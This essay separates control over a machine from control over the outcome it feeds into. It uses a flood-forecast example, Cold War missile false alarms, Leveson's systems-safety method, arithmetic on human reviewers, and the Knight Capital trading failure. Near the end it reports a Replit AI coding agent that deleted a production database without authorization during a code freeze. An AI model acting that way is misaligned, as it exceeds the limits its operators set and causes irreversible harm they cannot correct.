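# Controlling a machine and controlling the outcome it feeds into

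## What is the difference between controlling a machine and controlling what comes of it?

Machines now advise on or carry out many decisions that people used to make alone, from granting a loan to choosing a target in war. People who worry about this usually ask whether humans are still in control. Control can mean the ability to act on the machine, for example by correcting it or switching it off, or the ability to decide what finally happens, whatever the machine has produced. The driver of an ordinary car has both abilities, but in other cases they can belong to different people.

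Suppose the national weather service runs a computer model that forecasts floods, and the mayor of a river town receives a forecast that the river will crest the following night half a metre above the top of the levee. She is not a hydrologist and could not correct a mistake in the model. She cannot switch the model off, because it runs on computers in the capital that she has no access to. She cannot stop its use either, because the weather service sends its forecasts to every town on the river whether or not the mayors want them. But the law gives only her the power to order an evacuation. She can evacuate the town because of the forecast, or she can disregard it and leave everyone at home. If the model had forecast low water, she could still have ordered an evacuation because the river looked dangerous to her.

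The flood model is a decision-support system, a machine whose output informs someone else's decision. The mayor has no direct control over the model itself. Direct control is the ability to change what a machine does or whether it runs. Its three forms are preventing the machine's errors, shutting it down, and stopping or withdrawing its deployment.

Preventing errors can mean repairing code, collecting better data, or setting limits before the machine starts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an elaborate version of setting limits in advance. The head of a research group lets an AI agent handle her correspondence, dozens of items an hour, and cannot approve each reply without losing the time she hoped to save. So she gives the agent rules, values and conditions for handing a message back to her, then reads the logs afterwards and revises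 the rules. A person can have one of the three forms of direct control without having the others. For example, a worker beside a factory press may be able to reach the emergency stop but have no say in whether the factory keeps the press.

The mayor does have overall control over whether the town evacuates. Overall control is the ability to determine whether an outcome occurs, whatever output the machine gives, including a wrong one. The inclusion of wrong outputs is the most important part of this definition. A second mayor, upstream, might be required by statute to evacuate whenever the forecast crest is higher than the levee. She signs the same kind of order, but a high forecast has already settled the outcome, because she has no lawful way to keep people at home even if the forecast is wrong.

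Let *m* stand for the machine's output and *a* for the person's action, and let the outcome depend on both. The person has overall control over an outcome *O* if, for every *m* the machine might produce, she has some action *a* that brings *O* about and another that prevents it. She has direct control over the machine if she can change which outputs it produces or prevent it from producing any.

The notation covers every output of the machine, but not everything that could go wrong in the world. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand (2023) consider a much stricter notion, the capacity to *ensure* an outcome, which would require a person to bring it about under all possible external conditions. Hardly anybody has that capacity. If the only bridge out of town collapses at noon, the mayor cannot empty the town, and nobody would attribute this to the flood model. Her control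 also depends on which outcome is meant. She decides whether there is an evacuation, but she does not control whether the river rises and only partly controls whether anybody drowns, since some people will refuse to leave.

### Matters of degree

Both abilities come in degrees. The mayor can evacuate the whole town whatever the forecast if she has two days' notice, but with three hours she can perhaps evacuate only the streets along the river. An engineer at the weather service might fix a known fault in the model in an afternoon but need a year to correct a tendency to underestimate snowmelt.

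*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that a person who oversees a machine is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access (roughly, she can know what she needs to know), self-control and fitting intentions. The paper treats effectiveness as a matter of degree, and the amount of power or knowledge that is enough in one setting may not be enough in another. The conditions can also fail separately. For example, an overseer may have self-control but no power to intervene, or have full power to intervene but be unwilling to make the effort.

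The list is about oversight of machines, but it roughly fits the mayor too, and her greatest weakness is lack of knowledge. If she has full legal power but can't tell a broken gauge from a rising river, she can still decide whether the town evacuates. She has much less control over whether the town evacuates if a flood is coming and otherwise stays put. People who say that a human "has the final decision" are often thinking of the first outcome when the second is the one that matters.

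A person can have control without exercising it. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014), in *Who’s Afraid of Robots?*, argue that a lack of direct and conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear machines, and much of their case rests on separating control, which is a capacity, from the activity of controlling. Their security guard spends the night watching the entrance of a bank but has no control, because robbers come in from underneath without her noticing. Conversely, a practised walker has control over her steps without attending to them. By the same reasoning, a mayor who follows the forecast nine times out of ten may have overall control every time, provided that she really could have done otherwise. Experiments are needed to find out whether people in her position really could.

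### Where the words come from

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio also use the words "direct" and "overall" control, for a similar but not identical contrast. Their example is a university corridor where the lights come on automatically. The members of the department no longer work a switch, but they keep overall control as long as they take part in some decision-making process that could reverse the change, such as a vote at the next department meeting. They do not need a shut-down button. If the university's administrators installed the lights and the department had no influence on the decision, the department has no control over the lights, however well they serve it.

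So what Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio call overall control includes a say in withdrawing the machine, which is a form of direct control under the definitions above. The flood case shows why it helps to distinguish control of the machine from control of the outcome. The mayor has no say in whether the weather service keeps using its model, so on the corridor test she would seem to have no control at all, yet she decides about the evacuation. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio add a harder case about war, in which a political leader had access to the decision to hand military tasks to autonomous drones but has no button to shut them down. The leader may be responsible for what follows, but it would be odd to say that she still controls the drones.

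Di Nucci later took this point further in a GAEI guest post, *Are drones out of control?* He argued that he had more control over his bicycle by locking it in a courtyard than by watching it all day, because the lock did the job better than he could. Similarly, he argued, armed forces that delegate tasks to drones gain control "over the overall task or mission". Used this way, "control" means something close to reliably achieving a goal. That is valuable, but it differs from being able to decide what happens. If the lock jams, the bicycle stays in the courtyard even when its owner wants to ride it home.

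Other philosophers draw related distinctions using different terms. Van de Poel and Sand, for example, separate a person's control over her own action from the question of whether the outcome responds to that action. The labels "direct" and "overall" matter little. The "overall control" test in international law is separate from this distinction. Under that test, an armed group counts as acting on a state's behalf if the state has enough control over it.

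### Four people and a flood

Being able to control a machine, or what comes of it, is a fact about a person, not about the machine. On the same wet night, one person can control both a flood model and the outcome it feeds into, another only the model, a third only the outcome, and a fourth neither.

| | Controls the outcome | Does not control the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls the machine** | The mayor of a large city that owns its flood model. Her staff can correct it, switch it off or scrap it on her instructions, and she decides whether to evacuate. | The chief engineer of the weather service. She can correct the model or take it out of service, but she has no authority to evacuate anybody. |
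| **Does not control the machine** | The mayor of the river town. She can do nothing about the model, and she decides whether to evacuate. | A bedridden patient in the town's hospital. He can do nothing about the model, and other people decide whether the ambulances come. |

The same model appears in three of the four cells, so we can't answer the question "Is this machine under human control?" without specifying which human and control over what. A group can also have both kinds of control when no single member does. For example, if the chief engineer and the mayor of the river town can reach each other by telephone, together they can correct the forecast and order the evacuation.

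### What exactly does a person control?

Philosophers who have analyzed the phrase "human control" ask what is being controlled. The possibilities include a machine's training data, the inputs it receives in use, its outputs, the decision to use it for a given purpose at all, and its place in society. Each of these has a counterpart in the flood case, and some involve controlling the machine while others involve controlling what comes of it.

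The flood model is trained on decades of gauge readings. If engineers leave out the great flood of a century ago, the model may underestimate great floods, and the mayor cannot put the missing records back. But if someone tells her about the omission, she can distrust the forecast in the weather where it is likely to fail. This gives her more control over whether the town evacuates at the right time, even though she has no more direct control over the model. Openness about training data is therefore useful even to people who have no direct control over the machine.

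Whoever maintains the gauges and the rain radar controls the inputs. Inputs are easier to control in a closed setting than in an open one. The manager of a factory hall can decide in advance what a robot will encounter there, but nobody can do that for a car on a public road. A river in flood is more like the public road than the factory hall, because it carries off gauges.

"Control over outputs" can mean two things. The weather service exercises direct control if it restricts the model to forecasting water levels and never lets it recommend evacuation. Overall control is control over what people do about a forecast, such as one of half a metre above the levee. Writers on the subject often treat outputs and consequences as the same thing. They nearly are in a weapon that fires by itself, but with a decision-support system, a person comes between the output and its consequences.

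The decision to use a machine is also direct control, in its third form, and in the flood case the weather service or the legislature above it makes that decision. The machine's place in society fits neither definition well. After ten years of good forecasts, the town council may allow building on the flood plain, and the lock-keeper who used to judge the river by eye may retire without being replaced. No output of the model caused these changes, and no single person decided on them. The mayor still decides whether the town evacuates on a given night, but she now has more people to move and less information to base her decision on. The two kinds of control concern a given machine and a given outcome, so they don't describe such slow changes well.

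### Do the two kinds collapse into one?

Shutting a machine down is also a way of controlling what comes of it, so one may doubt that these are two kinds of control. Suppose a sluice gate opens automatically when the water reaches a certain level. Someone who cuts the power while the gate is closed keeps the meadow behind it dry, and that single act controls both the machine and the outcome.

That is true, but the distinction only requires that a person can have one ability without the other. The two coincide at the sluice gate because nothing else intervenes between the machine and the meadow. When something does, they separate. An engineer who takes the flood model offline has not decided whether people evacuate, because the mayor can still order an evacuation or decide against one without a forecast.

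van de Poel and Sand take over from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza a distinction that shows why. A consequence-particular includes the way in which a thing came about; a consequence-universal is the state of affairs however it came about. By switching off the model the engineer rules out the particular consequence that the town evacuates because of tonight's forecast. The universal one, that the town evacuates, remains open, and overall control is control over that.

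An off switch may also give only half of what overall control requires. A nurse who can do nothing but switch off a ventilator can cause the death of a patient who depends on it, but she cannot prevent that death if the machine is delivering too little air.

A person can also have almost no direct control over a machine but a good deal of overall control. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines an automated car factory that a human operator starts with a button and that cannot stop until the car is finished or the process fails. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts and produce a car that works but departs from the intended design. Calderonio asks whether the robots acted, and answers that they only executed a program. If we add an inspector at the factory gate who may refuse to release a car, she decides whether anybody drives it, even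 though she cannot stop or correct any of the robots.

Controlling a machine therefore partly overlaps with controlling the outcome. Changing the machine is one of several ways to determine an outcome, and how well it works depends on how much lies between the machine and the outcome and on what happens when the machine stops.

Another worry is about what counts as the "machine". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes sociotechnical systems, in which people and devices divide tasks and affect one another. On this view, the flood-warning system consists of gauges, a model, forecasters, a telephone line and the mayor. Her decision then happens inside the system, and controlling the outcome is the same as controlling the system.

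It makes sense to define the system this broadly because an inquiry limited to the machine can miss some causes of an accident. The encyclopedia gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, overconfidence in the software and poor investigation of earlier accidents. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages, most of which had no bearing on patients' safety, that she tended to ignore them.

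But redrawing the system's boundary to include the mayor gives nobody new powers. She still cannot correct the model, and its engineers still cannot order an evacuation. Explaining an accident or preventing the next one requires asking which component can alter which, and so distinguishing control of the machine from control of the outcome again within the larger system. The distinction also applies at the new boundary, because the larger system produces an evacuation order, and whether people live depends on roads, weather and neighbours with cars.

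The objection does show that the two terms are relative to a boundary, so whoever uses them must say where the machine stops. The natural place is the artefact that produces the output, but even that boundary is sometimes unclear. Suppose the weather service extends its model to recommend evacuations, and its engineers retrain it every year on what mayors actually did. Tonight's order will then have some effect on next year's recommendations, so the mayor has a little direct control over the model after all, though it is slow, weak and shared with every other mayor on the river.

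### Control and blame

Much of the interest in control comes from its tie to responsibility. The control condition says that a person is responsible only for what was sufficiently under her control. Van de Poel and Sand adopt the wording "People are blameworthy only for things within their control". The American Philosophical Association's blog (Blog of the APA, 2023) draws a conclusion that troubles many people: if a computer system refuses a loan and no person controlled the decision, then no person is responsible for it. This argument concerns only the computer's decision. In the river town, someone may still have controlled the evacuation even though nobody controlled the forecast.

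A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm, blame seems called for, and nobody can fairly be blamed. In a 2004 passage that Calderonio quotes, the philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote that the problem arises because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions". Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) call the concept incoherent and prefer to speak of control gaps, in which an agent's actual causal control differs from the moral control it ought to have.

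Meaningful human control is the demand that people have more than nominal control over what autonomous systems do. It arose in the debate on autonomous weapons and has since spread to cars, surgical robots and AI in general. The best-known philosophical version, as Baum and colleagues restate it, requires that the system's behaviour vary with the relevant human reasons, and that at least one person involved in its design or operation both understand the system and be someone who can appropriately be held responsible for what it does. The phrase "meaningful human control" does not itself specify whether people must control the weapon or the attack.

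## How can people control an outcome when they cannot control the machine?

People who cannot correct or stop a machine can still keep its errors from doing harm if someone can check its output and act differently in time. The best-documented examples come from the Cold War, when computers on both sides falsely indicated nuclear attacks several times.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from the satellites watching for American missile launches. Sirens went off and a screen flashed "launch". According to *Hitting the Books*, an extract from Imbrie and Buchanan's history of AI and war, the system then reported two more missiles and another two after that, the screen changed to "missile strike", and the computer rated its confidence in the attack at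 the highest level.

Petrov could do almost nothing about the system. He could not correct the program that classified the satellite signals, and its designers were proud that a computer made that assessment. He could not hold back the alarm either. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) reports that an alert had already gone automatically to general staff headquarters. But he could still tell the command centre above him whether he believed the warning, and he called to say it was false.

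Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that he thought five missiles were too few for an American attack, that he did not entirely trust the recently installed satellite system, and that ground radars still showed nothing minutes later. O'Reilly's *Epilogue*, the end of a book about software, also quotes him as saying that attacks do not start from just one base. The warning was false. The satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off cloud tops, and the program that should have filtered it out had failed. But Petrov's reasons did not prove this, because Soviet leaders feared a strike on themselves and their command posts, and such a strike might well begin with a few missiles.

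The popular story that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war leaves out the chain of command above him. At least three higher levels might also have recognized the alarm as false: the headquarters of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Only the very top could decide to act on the alarm. *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017), from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests that the result could have been worldwide thermonuclear war if an officer who simply trusted the system had been in Petrov's place. The chain of command makes this less likely than it sounds.

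People also dispute what Soviet leaders would have done if everyone below them had believed the alarm. The popular version assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched as soon as its sensors showed an attack. Specialists who reject that version argue that Soviet forces were meant to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived. They say a false alarm could at most have led to a preliminary command to ready the forces, and no missile would have been launched before nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear strategy whom O'Reilly also quotes, considered the episode the closest the world had come to accidental nuclear war, because the Soviets thought the American government was preparing to strike first. The sceptics argue from Soviet doctrine, whereas Blair was considering what frightened leaders might have done. Petrov did not know how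 the General Staff would react if he confirmed the attack, and nobody knows now.

So Petrov controlled one piece of advice to the people who had overall control over whether the Soviet Union launched its missiles. He had neither that overall control nor direct control over the satellite system. If the sceptics are right, the rule of waiting for explosions mattered more than any officer's judgement, because under that rule no output of the satellite system could cause a launch by itself.

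### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The American system used satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars to then track the missile. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts. These included the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, and a command centre in the Pentagon. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to all four posts.

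When something looked suspicious, the posts conferred. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes three stages. Duty officers first held a missile display conference. The second stage, a threat assessment conference, brought in more senior people, and the third, a missile attack conference, would have included the president. From January 1979 to June 1980 there were 3,703 routine missile display conferences and 147 about possible threats. There were four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that an external physical signal led to every routine conference, which was not true of the alarms described below.

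On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a Soviet attack somehow got into NORAD's live warning displays. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's display showed over 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed discrepancies, and in less than six minutes they established that the attack was not real. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says this took eight minutes.

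Accounts differ on how much the forces reacted. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, reports that ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown was writing in secret to his own president days after the event, which makes his account more credible, but he was also defending his department.

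The next alarms came from a faulty chip. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and the number soon jumped to 200. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, while his staff telephoned NORAD and learned that it had no sign of a launch. According to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, the Pentagon's display later showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all already landed. The alert lasted about half an hour. Three days later the false warnings returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and the crews started their engines again.

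NORAD's computer constantly sent the other posts a message to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route, so the officers there could not see what their computer was sending. Hart and Goldwater explain that people could recognize the error because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Nobody at SAC could repair NORAD's computer that night, but they did not need to know what was wrong with it to recognize the error.

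The two senators concluded that "the total system worked properly" because people had recognized that the data were false and prevented any irrevocable step. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, was less reassured. Its 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, called the November and June failures preventable and said they had nearly caused an international crisis. Four years later, GAO testified to Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

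According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same false alarm could have gone worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the June alarm, Soviet submarines launched four missiles in an exercise, and one seemed to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the officers checking the alarm against their sensors would have found a real launch.

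### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in systems that depend on software, has a theory that explains how a process that included a defective computer could end harmlessly. According to *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), older methods of safety analysis treated an accident as a chain of component failures and human errors. In the early 2000s, Leveson proposed treating safety as a property of the whole system that emerges from how people, technical parts and the environment interact and control one another.

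Reliable parts therefore do not guarantee safety. Suppose a river gauge measures 9 metres and correctly sends the number 9 to a flood model that is designed to take readings in feet. Neither part has failed, but together they will miss a flood. A system can also be safe with some unreliable parts if other parts detect their errors and stop them from spreading, which is roughly what happened in June 1980.

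Leveson and John Thomas turned the theory into a method called System Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, which hazards could lead to them, and where the system's boundary lies. Then they draw a diagram of the controllers and the processes they control. A controller can be a person, an organization or an algorithm. It acts on a process through control actions and receives feedback about it. It also has a process model, its picture of what is going on. Next, the analysts look for unsafe control actions, such as an action that a controller takes at the wrong time or fails to take. Finally, they look for possible causes of each one, such as missing feedback or a mistaken process model.

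Applied to the American warning system as it stood on 3 June 1980, the main part of the diagram might look like this:

| Controller | Control action | Feedback | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD commander | Judges whether there is a threat | Data from all sensors, but no view of the messages leaving NORAD's computer | Confirms a false attack, or gives a correct judgement too late |
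| SAC duty controller | Sends bomber crews to their aircraft | NORAD's messages and some direct sensor data | Leaves crews in barracks during a real attack, or alerts them for a false one |
| President | Orders retaliation | Advice from the missile attack conference | Retaliates against an attack that is not happening |

Much of the confusion came from the gap in the first row. NORAD's officers had accurate information about the sky but no feedback about their own messages. SAC's controller had the feedback he needed, but he was instructed to alert the crews at any indication of an attack, without first comparing NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data.

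The repairs after June addressed both problems. NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format for routine checks, and SAC told its duty officer to compare the two sources under most conditions. A declassified document posted by the National Security Archive also describes a secure telephone link that the centres could use to override a false computer warning. A better chip would have prevented this error, but the extra feedback would also help against errors with other causes. That was important because NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again in tests, as Brown later told Carter.

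### How much does a reviewer help?

Leveson's method identifies ways control can fail but does not calculate how often they will happen. To know whether an extra check is worth having, people have to count errors, including those the check introduces.

Suppose a machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. An independent reviewer then checks every case and can overturn the machine's output. She catches 95% of the errors, which leaves 5. But she also wrongly overturns 0.5% of the 9,900 correct outputs, which adds 49.5 new errors on average. The total is about 55, so her review cuts the errors nearly in half.

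Now suppose that the reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of the correct outputs. She still catches 95 errors, but she adds 198, so the total rises to 203. That is about twice as many as the machine would have made alone, even though she correctly judges 98% of the correct outputs and 95% of the wrong ones.

In general, let *p* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*. Review lowers the error rate only if *f* is less than *pc*/(1 − *p*). In the example, that limit is 95/9,900, or about 0.96%.

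The break-even point falls as the machine improves. If the machine makes only 10 errors in 10,000 cases, the reviewer helps only if they wrongly overturn fewer than about 0.095% of correct outputs. The reviewer who nearly halved the first machine's errors would increase the better machine's errors from 10 to about 50.

All this assumes that the reviewer really examines each case. If she simply follows the machine in 80% of cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right, the figures change as follows:

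| | Machine errors that remain | Errors the reviewer adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Reviewer with 0.5% wrong overturning | 5 | 49.5 | about 55 |
| Reviewer with 2% wrong overturning | 5 | 198 | 203 |
| Reviewer with 0.5% who follows the machine in 80% of cases | 81 | 9.9 | about 91 |

Following the machine does less damage if the reviewer knows when to do it. Suppose the machine marks 2,000 cases as uncertain, and 80 of its 100 errors are among them. If the reviewer examines only those cases, she leaves 4 of the 80 errors in place and adds about 10 by wrongly overturning correct outputs. With the 20 errors in the unexamined cases, the total is about 34, fewer than if she had examined everything. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, can test whether real people defer this selectively.

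The calculation also assumes only two possible answers, so overturning a wrong one always produces the right one. With more options, a reviewer can correctly reject the machine's answer and then choose another wrong one.

### When one kind of error costs more

So far every error has counted the same, but leaving a machine's error in place is often much more or much less harmful than overturning a correct output. Let *r* be the harm from a wrong overturning divided by the harm from a machine error that nobody catches. The reviewer prevents 95 machine errors and adds 9,900*f* wrong overturnings, so she is worth having only if 95 is greater than 9,900*fr*. If she wrongly overturns 2% of correct outputs, *r* must be below about 0.48, and if she wrongly overturns 0.5%, below about 1.92.

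Suppose a pharmacy's computer clears 10,000 prescriptions, 100 of which are dangerous. A pharmacist who checks them keeps 95 patients from getting a dangerous drug, but she also wrongly stops 2% of the safe prescriptions, causing 198 needless calls to doctors. She causes more errors than she prevents, yet nearly everybody would want her to keep checking.

The opposite happens in a factory where a sensor stops a press whenever a hand seems to be in the way. Out of 10,000 stops, 100 are needless. A supervisor who can overrule the sensor corrects 95 of these, but if he also wrongly overrules 0.5% of the correct stops, he restarts the press about 50 times with a hand inside. No factory should give him this power, even though it nearly halves the number of errors, from 100 to about 55.

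In nuclear warning, acting on a false alarm might start a war, and dismissing a true one might mean losing the forces needed to respond. After the June alarms, Brown assured Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater likewise asked whether the officers who handled the false data so well could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. Nobody can measure how often such officers would wrongly dismiss a real attack, because there has never been one. But a government can make that error less dangerous by ensuring that enough of its forces can survive a first strike. It can then disbelieve a true warning for half an hour and still retaliate. This is why the Soviet posture, if the sceptics describe it correctly, made it safer to doubt a satellite warning.

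### Four conditions for overall control

Four conditions must hold for a person to have overall control. Three follow from the definition, and the fourth from the need to deal with wrong outputs.

To control the outcome, a person must have another action available. Rismani and colleagues analyse a Dutch system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies. The system alerts clinicians to start testing, and a clinician makes the final decisions. If it gives no alert, she can still order a blood test, as long as the hospital lets clinicians order tests without an alert. If the laboratory accepted only requests generated by the system, she could disagree with the system but would have no way to order the test.

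To control the outcome, a person also needs enough authority that others will carry out her decision. Petrov could call the alarm false, but he had no authority to order a launch or forbid one. The American system deliberately had NORAD assess an attack and others decide on the response. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping these tasks separate because each requires different judgements under great pressure. When one person has the information and another has the authority, the outcome depends on whether the first can reach and convince the second.

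The third requirement is enough time to notice the output, check it and carry out the alternative before the outcome is settled. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the White House aide William Odom learned by telephone that a submarine had apparently launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". A month later, officers took almost six minutes, or eight by the other account, to establish that the November attack was false, which would have been too long for the missile Odom had in mind.

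In another story about Odom, told by Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, Odom woke the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski to report that some 250 missiles were on their way, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was one minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980.

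Reversible actions can give people time to check whether an alarm is real. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) sent its crews to their aircraft at once because bombers need several minutes to escape an attack, and it could order them back to barracks if the alarm proved false. But a reversible action can still do harm if an opponent sees it. In 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might mistake an American alert for preparation for an attack and start a chain reaction. An official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

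The last condition is having information independent of the machine. A mayor who knows nothing about the river except the forecast cannot tell a wrong forecast of high water from a correct one. To correct the machine's errors, she needs other evidence that tends to differ depending on whether the forecast is right. This evidence can come from another instrument, such as the American radars, or from general knowledge, such as Petrov's belief that a real attack would involve more than five missiles.

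A reviewer is much less useful when her information is not independent of the machine's. Suppose half of the machine's 100 errors come from faulty records that she also relies on, so she cannot detect them, and she catches 95% of the other 50. That leaves 52.5 machine errors, and the 49.5 she adds bring the total to 102. She has slightly increased the number of errors, whereas with independent information she would have cut it by almost half. Using two kinds of sensor reduces this problem but does not remove it. RAND warns that some events could produce genuine-looking launch indications on satellites and radars at once, such as a country firing a conventional weapon from a converted nuclear missile.

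The four conditions can be hard to meet together, because gathering independent information takes time. A group can meet them collectively, as long as its members can coordinate before the deadline. Even someone who meets all four, and so could control the outcome, may be too tired or too trusting to do so. Effective human oversight therefore also depends on self-control and fitting intentions.

### Can people gain control by giving it up?

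Sometimes it seems better not to intervene at all. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci generalizes this in a 2021 book that van de Poel and Sand quote: "In order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it". He calls this a paradox, and explains that software is better than people at controlling cars and many other things, so people who care about control should leave it to the software.

The calculation about reviewers supports part of this. A manager who wants as few errors as possible should stop the reviewer from overturning the outputs of the machine that made 10 errors in 10,000 cases. If driving software causes fewer crashes than human drivers, people who want safe roads should let the software drive. They would give up control over each turn but get safer roads.

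The most serious objection is that getting a result is different from controlling it. If a driverless car takes its passenger safely home but she could not have stopped it or sent it elsewhere, she got what she wanted without controlling the result. The example of the corridor lights, from Di Nucci's own earlier work with Filippo Santoni de Sio, supports this objection.

Van de Poel and Sand take from the philosopher Robert Goodin a test for whether a person sees to it that something happens. She must satisfy herself that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process still works, and change or replace it if it doesn't. She does not have to do the work herself. So Di Nucci is right that people can hand a task to software and remain in control of the result, but by Goodin's test they must keep the ability to monitor the software and replace it.

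A road safety authority may well have more influence over the number of road deaths with a million driverless cars than it had when a million people drove in their own ways, because it can follow the cars' crash statistics and ban a version of the software that performs badly. It has given up control over individual journeys, but it can still withdraw the machine, which is a form of direct control. A passenger can't do that, so she may get a safer journey but have less control over it.

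The authority's control also depends on having a replacement for the software. If few people can still drive well after twenty years, banning a faulty version might cause more deaths than leaving it on the road. The authority would then have the information, the legal power and perhaps the time to act, but no good alternative.

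## When must the machine itself be controlled?

The officers who dealt with the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could leave a faulty computer running because it only produced warnings, and they had a few minutes to question them. If the computer had launched the missiles itself, nobody could have controlled the outcome without changing or stopping the computer. In several kinds of situation like this, overall control of the outcome fails unless somebody also has direct control of the machine.

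### Outputs that take effect by themselves

Some machines can bring about an outcome without anyone's cooperation. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database, which holds live data, without authorization. It did so during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. A person can refuse a recommendation to delete a database, but this agent deleted it directly. Evidently, nothing in the system enforced the freeze.

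Li and colleagues recommend placing checks before irreversible actions. If the agent has to ask a person before it deletes anything, that person gains overall control over deletions. But adding this check requires somebody to change what the agent can do, which is direct control. A backup makes deletions reversible without changing the agent. That works for databases, but not for a payment to a thief who then disappears, or for a weapon that nobody can recall.

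### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A machine's speed can leave people just as powerless, even when they are watching it. On 1 August 2012, an automated system at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, traded shares by mistake for about 45 minutes. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock market regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

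Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. Its servers still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program had counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the software and did not retest the program. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the signal for starting the old program. A technician failed to copy the new software to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

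On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth started the old program, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 1,500 trades a second. The prices of 37 of those stocks moved by more than 10%, so other investors also paid or received the wrong price. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

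Nobody could have controlled this outcome by judging the trades one at a time. Knight owned the router and its staff could control it directly, but they took 45 minutes to stop it. When the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool lagged and did not display the account's limit. Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. During the search, the team removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began running the old program too.

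Knight's staff needed a rule about when to disconnect the machine. Like the officers in June 1980, they did not need to know what was wrong with it. But even if they had disconnected it after five minutes, Knight would have lost about $50 million, assuming the losses built up evenly.

An automatic limit would have worked faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares were piling up, but had not connected it to the router. At that morning's average pace, the router would have passed the limit within a second. When harm builds up this quickly, people have to exercise direct control in advance, by deciding under what conditions the machine will stop.

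### Failures that nobody notices

Knight had some warning, though other failures produce none. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

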